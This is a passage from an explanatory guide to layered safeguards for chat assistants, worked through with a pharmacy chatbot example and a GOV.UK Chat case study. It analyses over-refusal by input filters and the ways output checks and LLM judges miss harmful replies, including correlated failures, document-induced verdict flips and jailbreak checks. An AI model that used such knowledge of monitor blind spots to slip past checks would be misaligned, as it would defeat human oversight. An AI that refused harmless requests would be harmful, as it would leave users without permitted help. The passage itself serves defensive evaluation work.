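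The software should leave the rejected draft out of the conversation history, or the model will read it again before its next reply, but should store it in a separate log for the people who maintain the prompt. If the judge flags the same mistake every day, the prompt needs fixing, and an operator that only counts the replies customers received won't notice the pattern.

### Checking text that the user is already reading

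Many chat services stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. This makes the wait feel shorter, but users read the beginning of a reply before the whole reply can be checked.

Ramnauth and colleagues criticise filters that act only after the model has produced its output, and argue for controls that prevent violations instead of detecting them. Their criticism matters less for an assistant that only sends text if the operator holds the reply back, since an unread reply can't mislead anyone, but it applies in full when the reply is streamed.

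Holding back a short reply until it is checked causes little delay. The pharmacy's limit of 100 words is roughly 130 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second finishes in under three seconds. The check adds to this. A 1,000-word reply would take about 26 seconds at the same speed, and few people would want to look at an empty screen for that long.

A common compromise is to check the text in chunks. The software holds back each chunk, checks it together with the text before it, and displays it while the model writes the next one. Microsoft's filter handles streamed replies this way by default.

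Microsoft also offers an asynchronous mode, which shows text immediately, before the check has finished. According to its documentation, a flag arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. A 100-word reply has around 600 characters, so a pharmacy customer could read all of it before the flag arrives.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, instead classifies each token of a reply as the assistant's model produces it, so the software can stop the text almost at once.

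Faster checking doesn't help when the start of a sentence is ambiguous. "You can take the powder" might continue with "whenever you like" or with "only if you stop taking the paracetamol". If the software stops the reply there, it may leave dangerous, incomplete advice on the screen. A missing warning is even harder to detect, because the warning could still come in the last sentence.

The instruction in the pharmacy's prompt to put warnings first is already a partial remedy. If a conversation involves two products with paracetamol, the software can hold back the opening sentence until it has confirmed that the sentence contains the warning, then stream the rest. For replies this short, though, it is simpler to check the whole text before showing any of it.

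### Adding a notice

A classifier's flag can add a notice alongside a reply instead of stopping it. On claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier that scans conversations for signs that someone may need help, including possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other resources for the user's country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. The banner is separate from Claude's reply, and Anthropic does not describe the classifier as blocking or replacing anything.

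This limits the harm of a false alarm. A novelist can ignore an unnecessary banner, but a blocked reply would interrupt her work, and for someone in real distress it could end a conversation that was helping. An operator can therefore set a much lower threshold for showing a notice than for blocking a reply. Anthropic gives no figures on how often its classifier is right or how many people use the banner.

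However, a notice doesn't fix a bad reply. Anthropic tested its models without a system prompt in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. In the other 14%, a banner would have appeared beside a reply that Anthropic considered inappropriate.

The bad reply also stays in the conversation, where it can influence later ones. In another test, Anthropic took real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly to people in distress, and asked newer models to continue them. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. Newer models seem to recover much better from an earlier mistake, but an operator can't assume that a cheaper or older model will. The pharmacy should use a notice as well as a block. If a customer mentions taking too many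 tablets, the website can show emergency advice at once, while the software separately checks the assistant's reply.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to display a crisis notice. It defines these chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot can do and not on how the company markets it.

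SB 243 prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. It must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

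The duty to refer someone to a crisis service depends on what the user writes, so an operator can't meet it by checking only the chatbot's replies. The statute doesn't prescribe a type of check or a maximum error rate.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis notices they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. The number will be hard to interpret because both false alarms and real crises increase it. Anyone who is injured because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

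SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and California has already amended it through SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026), keeps the AI disclosure and the crisis protocol but deletes SB 243's special duties towards users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its replacement duties start on 1 July, so the reminder requirement will apparently end six months before they apply.

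Those rules require more of an output check. Operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child, discouraging a child from raising health concerns with a professional, or claiming to be human. They must also prevent flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", which will be difficult to write into a policy that a judge model applies consistently. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A check that only passes or flags a reply isn't enough for that decision, because the operator also has to know how serious and immediate the danger is.

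### Handing over to a person

A human can deal with cases that no fallback covers, but the timing of the handover matters. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, analysed by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. In one group, an LLM system handled chats about certain standard problems while the worker supervised it and took over when necessary. The other group handled all chats themselves.

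Two algorithms monitored the AI's chats. One looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could handle. Either could pass the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled throughout, using the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message and the worker's record, among other things. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches:

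| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Length | Customer came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged the customer's frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more often | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points less often (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
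| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(The paper gives larger savings for the chats that the AI finished alone, at 64.6%, because it reads a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The proper conversion is about 48%.)

Workers who took over chats with technical problems recovered the situation completely, though it took some extra time. They did not fully recover chats in which the customer was already frustrated, and they put less effort into them. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases, and were less active in seeking information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when a chat seems beyond saving, but they consider timing the main cause, because the algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, after it had built up.

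The explanation is plausible, but the table probably overstates the damage done by a late handover. Although Alibaba assigned workers at random, the second row includes only customers who became frustrated, while the matched group includes everyone whose chat started in a similar way. Some of those customers would have been unhappy with a human too. The workers' pay may also have contributed, since for these chats it depended on how many they handled, not on quality.

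The same reasoning makes the last row more worrying. Chats that the AI finished alone had triggered no alarm, and no human had seen a need to step in, so they should have been the easy ones. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. An operator who assumes that customers are satisfied when no alarm goes off would have missed this. Customers rated only about 17% of all chats in the experiment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

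Ratings also rose slightly, by 0.09 points, in the chats that workers in the AI group still handled themselves. The workers switched away from those chats less often, presumably because the AI had taken over some of their work. Average ratings across the whole service did not change measurably, since the AI was eligible for only about 6% of all chats.

The system dates from 2024, and a current model would probably need help less often. The lesson for the pharmacy is to hand over to a pharmacist early. Alibaba's alarm responded to the customer's frustration, so it could go off only after something had gone wrong for her. An output check can flag a bad draft before she reads it, so a pharmacist who takes over then doesn't have to win back her trust. The experiment didn't test this kind of handover.

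Handing chats to people also requires enough staff. People took over about 65% of the AI's chats on Taobao, and a typical worker was handling about three chats at once. A pharmacy that promises a pharmacist after every flag will keep customers waiting on a busy day in November, and at 11 p.m. there may be nobody to take over. The fallback reply then has to tell the customer what to do until the morning.

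## How often output checks are wrong, and what combining layers achieves

Even an accurate output check can raise more false alarms than true ones, because a reasonably good assistant seldom writes a harmful reply. A pharmacist who takes over after a flag will therefore often find nothing wrong with the reply.

### Precision, recall and rarity

Recall is the share of harmful replies that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and it depends on how common harmful replies are. If h is the share of replies that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

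```
precision = (r × h) / (r × h + f × (1 − h))
```

Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 replies are harmful, and its check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful replies | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 acceptable replies | 999 | 98,901 |

Only about 9% of the flags (95 of 1,094) are correct. Perfect recall would barely change that, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%.

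Some dangers are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the pharmacy's check would have a precision of about 4.5% for suicidal thinking and 1% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

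Improving the prompt also lowers the check's precision. If the pharmacy cuts its harmful replies from 100 to 10, the check still blocks about 1,000 acceptable ones, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Customers are still safer, so low precision alone is not a reason to remove a check.

The effect of each false alarm matters more. If a flag only makes the assistant write a new draft, most of the 999 customers wait a few extra seconds. If the check's errors on the two drafts were independent, only about ten customers would get the fallback reply. The errors are often not independent, because a check that flags any mention of an overdose will flag the second draft too.

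### Test scores and live traffic

When harmful items are rare, most of a check's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items hides this problem. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, compared several checks for Polish on prompts from real users. Their own classifier had a false positive rate of 0.63%, and 77.65% of its flags were right. A rival of the same size had a false positive rate of 4.70%, and only 31.55% of its flags were right.

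*Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, notes that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4% in that comparison. Such broad checks score well on a set in which 43.7% of the items are harmful. However, some of their apparent false alarms may be correct under their own policies, which cover subjects, such as privacy, that the Polish categories leave out.

The first version of Bielik Guard flagged crime too readily. A corrected threshold reduced the smaller model's false positive rate on user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its recall on a set of mostly crime-related prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. A check that raises few false alarms can therefore still miss many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated checks raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and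 50.2% of harmful items, respectively.

It takes a lot of data to show that a false positive rate is low enough. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. In three of six categories, it flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages. The true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.2%, and at that rate the pharmacy would block about 3,200 of every 100,000 acceptable replies. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the pharmacy would need to test about 3,000 acceptable replies without a false alarm.

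Recall is even harder to measure on live traffic. In the pharmacy example, five harmful replies are among the nearly 99,000 that passed, so a pharmacist would have to read about 20,000 to expect to find one. Testers can write harmful examples instead, but the measured recall then depends on who writes them. Tuteliq Detect flagged 93.6% of the harmful messages that Claude wrote for the test and 89.5% of Gemini's. It flagged only 67.9% of those by a Qwen model, although there were just 28 of these.

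Detection also depended on the speaker. The service caught 95.1% of messages from people doing harm but 63.6% of reports from third parties about harm to someone else. Tuzhykov sent these reports without an optional setting meant for them, which may have lowered the second figure. An IT company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the study, and every message in it was synthetic. Still, if the pharmacy screens messages for emergencies, it should test the screening on messages like those a worried parent would write, as well as those a patient would.

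### When the check also reads documents

Many assistants answer using documents retrieved for each question, and the output check may receive those documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding the documents changes the check's verdicts. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful requests and had eight language models write replies, about 54,000 in all. They then ran five checks on each reply twice, once with the request alone and once with the passages added. The passages were harmless and the reply was identical, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

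The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% depending on the check. The researchers examined 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Since the other 36% were corrections, the net loss of accuracy was probably only two or three percentage points. But the flips make a check hard to test, because a test without documents doesn't reliably show how the check will perform when deployed with them. A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, the least stable output check, changed its verdict in 12.4% of cases with one passage and 15.5% with eight.

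The number of flips also depended on which model had written the reply, but not in a consistent way. Replies from Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B. She and colleagues could not explain this. An operator that replaces the assistant's model should therefore retest the check, even if the check itself has not changed.

The researchers then reworded the checks' prompts to warn that documents might appear and tell the model to ignore them. All five output checks flipped slightly less often. When the same models screened requests instead of replies, the new wording increased the proportion of flips for the worse in four of the five. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate on replies by only about 1.5 points. With the same setting, the smaller GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict.

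The pharmacy can't withhold all documents from its check, because the judge model needs the table of ingredients. The study used passages irrelevant to the verdict, so it doesn't show how much a useful document helps. As a precaution, the pharmacy could send only the rows for products in the conversation, and send the same rows during testing.

### Words that look dangerous

Some checks flag harmless requests because their wording resembles that of dangerous ones. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as checks on requests that combine text with images, audio or video. One part of the test paired phrases common in attempts to get round safety rules with ordinary images, audio and video. The phrases, the media and their combinations were all harmless. On average, the models flagged 46% of the requests with images, 29% of those with audio and 39% of those with video.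 For images, the rate ranged from 2% for OmniGuard-3B to 89% for Phi-4 Multimodal.

Another part replaced the content of requests with blank pictures, silence or meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all the filler texts. It also scored 80.3 out of 100 for catching harmful requests, but a model that flags nearly everything would catch most of them anyway. Extra safety training raised two other models' safety scores, but their scores for avoiding these two kinds of false alarm fell by 12.4 and 30.7 points.

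Wang and colleagues tested requests rather than replies, and every example in their test of misleading phrases included an image, a recording or a video. Results for text alone may be better. In Tuzhykov's study, Tuteliq Detect flagged none of 133 warnings and educational texts about fraud and abuse, and it flagged 5.8% of harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by only a few words.

The pharmacy's own subject is likely to be difficult to check, however. In *Omni-UBench*, the four leading models averaged 73% accuracy on unlicensed professional advice, compared with 90% on plainly unsafe content such as fraud. The pharmacy could test its check with pairs of similar sentences. "Don't take both, because you could overdose" should pass, and "You can take both, because you won't overdose" should not.

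### Filtering requests and reviewing replies

Many operators also filter requests before the model answers. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this causes over-refusal because requests are blocked without checking how the model would have replied. For example, a question about an overdose may look dangerous even though the right answer could save a life. Checking the reply instead should prevent such refusals.

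Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both approaches. Jev is a commercial model that outputs only a probability for each permitted answer, here whether a request or reply is harmful. They used it to guard a very small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested 720 harmful requests and 250 safe ones. The strict filter blocked requests with a harm score of at least 0.5. The looser one blocked only those scoring at least 0.9, and could be combined with a review of replies to requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.9.

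| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Strict input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Looser input filter | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Looser input filter and output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The strict filter removed nearly all answers to harmful requests, but refused nine times as many safe requests. Any response that was not a refusal counts as an answer here, even if it was harmless. A researcher who read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests found six that were safe.

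Reviewing outputs added little. It blocked 13 of 79 replies, and only seven of those contained harmful content. It blocked 7 of 36 replies to harmful requests and 6 of 43 replies to safe ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups. One likely reason is that Jev received the reply without the question. The input filter had also already removed the obvious cases, leaving the harder ones.

A simpler system without output review did slightly better. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted the input filter so that both systems refused 4.0% of safe requests, the simpler one answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 5.6% for the one with output review. They also tuned the thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest. The best settings they found didn't use output review. They had capped refusals of safe requests at 10% during tuning, but the rate on the new requests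 was 14%.

These percentages don't predict results in a real service, because almost three-quarters of the requests were harmful and the safe ones, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, were written to sound dangerous. They also don't mean that an operator can do without an output check. If a customer asks whether she can take a cold powder with paracetamol, no input filter should stop the question, because it is harmless and only the answer can be dangerous.

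### Searching for the best combination

The prompt and the filter affect each other's results, so it makes sense to test them together. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested 48 combinations of four optional safety paragraphs in the system prompt and three filter settings on Mistral-7B. Each combination was tested with 50 requests for malicious code, 50 attempts to get around safety rules and 50 harmless requests.

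With so few prompts, it is hard to tell whether a filter setting works well or got a good result by chance. On the code requests, with no extra prompt text, the "strict" setting lowered the share of harmful results from 48% to 38%, a difference of only five requests. This setting replaced a reply when its harm score reached 0.8. The "mild" setting acted at 0.5 and so blocked more, yet 44% of results were still harmful. A looser filter can't be safer, so "strict" probably did better than "mild" by chance.

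The scoring is a bigger problem. The same classifier filtered the replies and scored the results, and Abdulkadir acknowledges that the two steps would share any blind spot. The classifier may also have counted refusals as harmful. The mild filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, but the classifier still counted 44% of the final results as harmful. If it used the same threshold for scoring, it must have been counting the filter's own refusals, perhaps because it was given the malicious request along with them. The figures therefore don't show how many harmful replies a user would have received.

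The search method is still useful. An optimisation program ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir retested the best five combinations on all the prompts. This took about a fifth as many replies as testing all 48 combinations in full, and found settings about as good as the best from that full search. The pharmacy could use a similar short test to discard poor combinations, then have a pharmacist mark the replies from the remaining ones to new questions.

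### What a second layer leaves behind

If a share b of replies is bad after the prompt has had its effect, and the check misses a share m of those bad replies, the share that reaches customers is

```
remaining = b × m
```

Suppose 1% of replies are still bad with the prompt in place, and the output check misses 10% of those. Then 0.1% of all replies, or 100 in 100,000, are bad and get through. But the miss rate m has to be the rate for the bad replies this particular assistant produces. If the check misses half of those because both layers share a blind spot, 0.5% of all replies, or 500 in 100,000, are bad and get through, even if the check missed only 10% of the bad replies in a published test.

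The value of m is probably higher in use, because a revised prompt prevents the obvious mistakes first and the remaining ones are likely to be subtle. A judge model may also lack the same facts that the assistant lacks.

A second check raises the same question. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad replies, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

```
both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))
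```

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives this formula and points out that the usual argument for stacking safeguards assumes that ρ is zero. Two checks that each miss 10% would then let only 1% through. With a correlation of 0.43, they let through 4.9%. The second check is still worth having because it roughly halves the misses, but this is far less than the tenfold reduction expected if ρ were zero.

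Each added check also produces false alarms. Two checks that each flag 1% of acceptable replies will together flag up to 2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they ran the whole stack.

### Evidence of shared failures

The most direct measurement concerns actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database, rather than chat replies. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four LLM judges and a set of 174 fixed text patterns on 560 actions that a safeguard should have stopped. This table counts an action as caught if the check referred it to a human:

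| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges both missed the same action nearly five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The failures of the patterns and the judge were very close to independent. This contrast remained when referrals counted as misses, with a median correlation of 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the patterns and a judge.

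A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. After Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, the patterns alone missed a fifth fewer actions. But they caught exactly the same ones as before among the actions that groups of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of all the actions still caught a few that the judges had let through.

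Fixed patterns probably work better on computer commands than on conversation, where the same bad advice can be worded in countless ways. They also work only if someone foresaw the danger. They missed 52.9% on a set of actions from a field they weren't written for. A correlation between two judges doesn't prove that they reason alike, because some cases are hard for any check. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure.

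*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closer to the pharmacy's case. It compares the verdicts of Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges with those of human raters on essays, chatbot replies and other texts marked against written criteria. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The criteria mostly concerned quality, not danger, and some of the apparent errors may reflect unwritten habits of the human raters, who tended to mark more generously. Even so, Jev's mistakes were not different from the LLM judges', although it is built quite differently from a model that reasons in text.

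This limits a popular way of saving money, in which a cheap check decides the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a better judge. The first step can work well. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a check that passed on the half of cases it was least confident about cut its error on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. But the second judge has to be right where the first is wrong. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such arrangements, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. The arrangements did save money, since the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

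Nor does a large panel of judges solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more would help very little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five.

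This problem predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Language models may be more prone to this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, and when they share a developer or a basic design. The pharmacy should therefore avoid using the assistant's own model as its judge, although using another developer's model will only partly help.

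A better second check for the pharmacy would be an ordinary program that uses the table of ingredients to flag any reply recommending two products that contain paracetamol. But if the program relies on the assistant's own model to identify the products, a powder that the model doesn't recognise will get past both.

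## GOV.UK Chat: the layers in one public service

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chat assistant, combines a prompted LLM with an LLM-based output check. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services using guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, has developed the assistant since 2023 and has published design decisions, test results and most of the code.

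### The first experiment

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning the model. The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for pages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The prompt also included instructions to rely mainly on those pages.

The first three phases of testing took place inside government and included a red-teaming exercise, in which colleagues from other departments tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, and GDS invited 1,000 more to a private pilot. In GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed said the answers were useful. But experts who marked a sample of answers found them too inaccurate for a government website. A few answers contained invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous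 or inappropriate questions.

Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A pharmacy could have the same problem, since customers may trust its chat assistant as they would a pharmacist.

### The decision of July 2024

In February 2024, GDS decided to turn the prototype into a public pilot. According to its *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), GDS planned to finish the ordinary software early so that only the less familiar problem of "taming an LLM" would remain when outside pressure grew.

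More red-teaming then exposed problems that the team did not believe it could solve with prompt engineering. It therefore decided to check every answer after generation. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record dated 9 July, compares three ways to build the check:

| Option | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate LLM call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive and more likely to hit the provider's usage limits |
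| One LLM call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt might fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accurate and tailored | Needs a large training set and retraining, and costs more to run |

GDS chose the single call, using GPT-4o. It reported good accuracy in tests but gave no scores. It also reported that the single call was cheaper and faster than separate calls or its preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The pilot's deadline also influenced the choice.

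The record states that "no evidence based comparison will be available" for the check, because GDS would not fine-tune a model. For the assistant as a whole, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived web page, states that retrieval gives better accuracy than fine-tuning because GOV.UK changes so often. The reason is plausible, but the page includes no measurements to support it.

GDS was right to worry about a prompt with many rules, and it put off examining how the rules' order and priority affected the check.

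The team worried more about false positives than false negatives because false positives would make the service less useful. It was willing to let the check miss some inappropriate answers in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a small trial, but a missed answer matters more once anyone can use the service.

### From question to answer

By July 2025, GDS had switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude, which it runs on Amazon's cloud platform, as GDS's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) shows. A question now takes roughly this path:

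```
user's question
      |
      v
pattern check for personal data --- found ---> reject the question
      |
      v
jailbreak check (LLM) ------------- fail ----> refuse
      |
      v
question routing (LLM) --- not a clear question
      |                    about guidance ---> greet, decline or
      |                                        ask what the user means
      v
search of GOV.UK guidance
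      |
      v
answer generation (LLM)
      |
      v
output check (LLM) --------------- flagged --> withhold the answer
      |
    passed
      |
      v
answer with links to its sources
```

The first check is ordinary code that looks for patterns such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. The second uses an LLM to check whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, which tries to trick the system into giving an inappropriate reply. Another LLM call then sorts the remaining questions and selects a response from a fixed set, much as DiagGPT's Topic Manager selects an action. A request for advice, for example, gets a different response from a question about published guidance.

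GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, filtering leaves about 100,000 of them. Software splits these at their headings into about 700,000 passages and searches for those closest in meaning to the question. It also uses the document type to favour current and authoritative guidance.

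The system prompt tells the model to base its answer only on these passages and to cite them. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that changing the prompt and the format of the model's input and output significantly improved accuracy and completeness.

The output check sends the finished answer to an LLM along with a numbered list of rules. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules exclude. If the answer is acceptable, the model returns `False | None`. If it breaks the third and fourth rules, the model returns `True | "3, 4"`, and a program converts the numbers into names. Developers can also ask the model to explain a verdict, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not give the real reason.

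Outsiders can't read the full rules because GDS decided in January 2025 to publish the code but keep the prompts and some settings private, about 80 kilobytes in all. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team's tests had shown that the prompts would give attackers a significant advantage. The prompts also contained inflammatory language, as examples of what the system should not write. Those are good reasons for secrecy, but they mean outsiders can judge the check only by its results.

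The check is probably weak at catching factual errors, so a wrong statement about tax could pass if its tone was suitable. DSIT describes the check as covering advice, language, tone and quality, and GDS doesn't mention comparing each answer with the retrieved passages. GDS does score answers for agreement with their sources, but as part of its testing.

The other weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4 is the only LLM listed in the record for sorting questions, writing answers and checking them. A model that misreads a passage when it writes an answer may repeat the mistake when it checks. GDS has more variety in testing, where its public set of tools, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models as judges.

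### Two public pilots

The first public pilot began in November 2024 on the web, with links from selected business pages of GOV.UK. Beforehand, GDS strengthened its output check and worked with the government's AI Safety Institute, but it warned in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that jailbreaking remained possible. The second pilot took place in the GOV.UK app in 2025 and lasted four weeks. The main results are in GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

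| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Web pilot | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| App pilot | 641 users, 2,670 questions |
| Accuracy | 76% at the earliest benchmark, 90% at the latest |
| In-scope questions answered | 88% |
| Jailbreak attempts in both pilots | 508, all blocked |
| Average wait for an answer | 10.7 seconds |

Experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. If the accuracy score and the answer rate apply to the same questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

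GDS attributes the rise in accuracy to both its data scientists' work and better models. It doesn't say how much each contributed, and this can't be worked out from the published figures because the team changed the model, the search, the prompt and the handling of unclear questions during the project. To separate the effects, GDS would have to run the old system with the new model and the new system with the old model. The results would be useful to other operators, who could get any improvement that comes from the model by upgrading.

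The jailbreak result is good but hard to interpret. The 508 attempts were about 2% of all questions, and GDS doesn't explain how it identified them. If it relied on the jailbreak check, the total would leave out any attempt that the check failed to detect. Even if the count is complete, 508 failed attempts with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%.

GDS hasn't published a false positive rate for its output check in its accounts of the pilots, although it singled out that rate in 2024 as something to watch. DSIT says the team used precision and recall to test the parts of the system that classify text, but gives no figures. The check can't have blocked more than the 12% of in-scope questions that went unanswered, and some of those probably failed for other reasons, such as a search that found nothing relevant. In the web pilot, the system also left some questions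 unanswered because of how they were phrased, so GDS added the ability to ask users what they meant.

The published results also omit any measure of consistency, such as pass^k. GDS may have measured this internally, since consistent answers are one of its six criteria for evaluating the system.

Users wait 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the latest models were more accurate but slower than earlier ones, and partly because each check is a further LLM call. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. They also liked streaming, but GDS has held it back because some of the checks would need a redesign first.

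The higher accuracy had no visible effect on what users thought of the service. In the app pilot, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. However, GDS analysed only 45 survey responses from that pilot, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, and the two groups of users were different.

### Since the release

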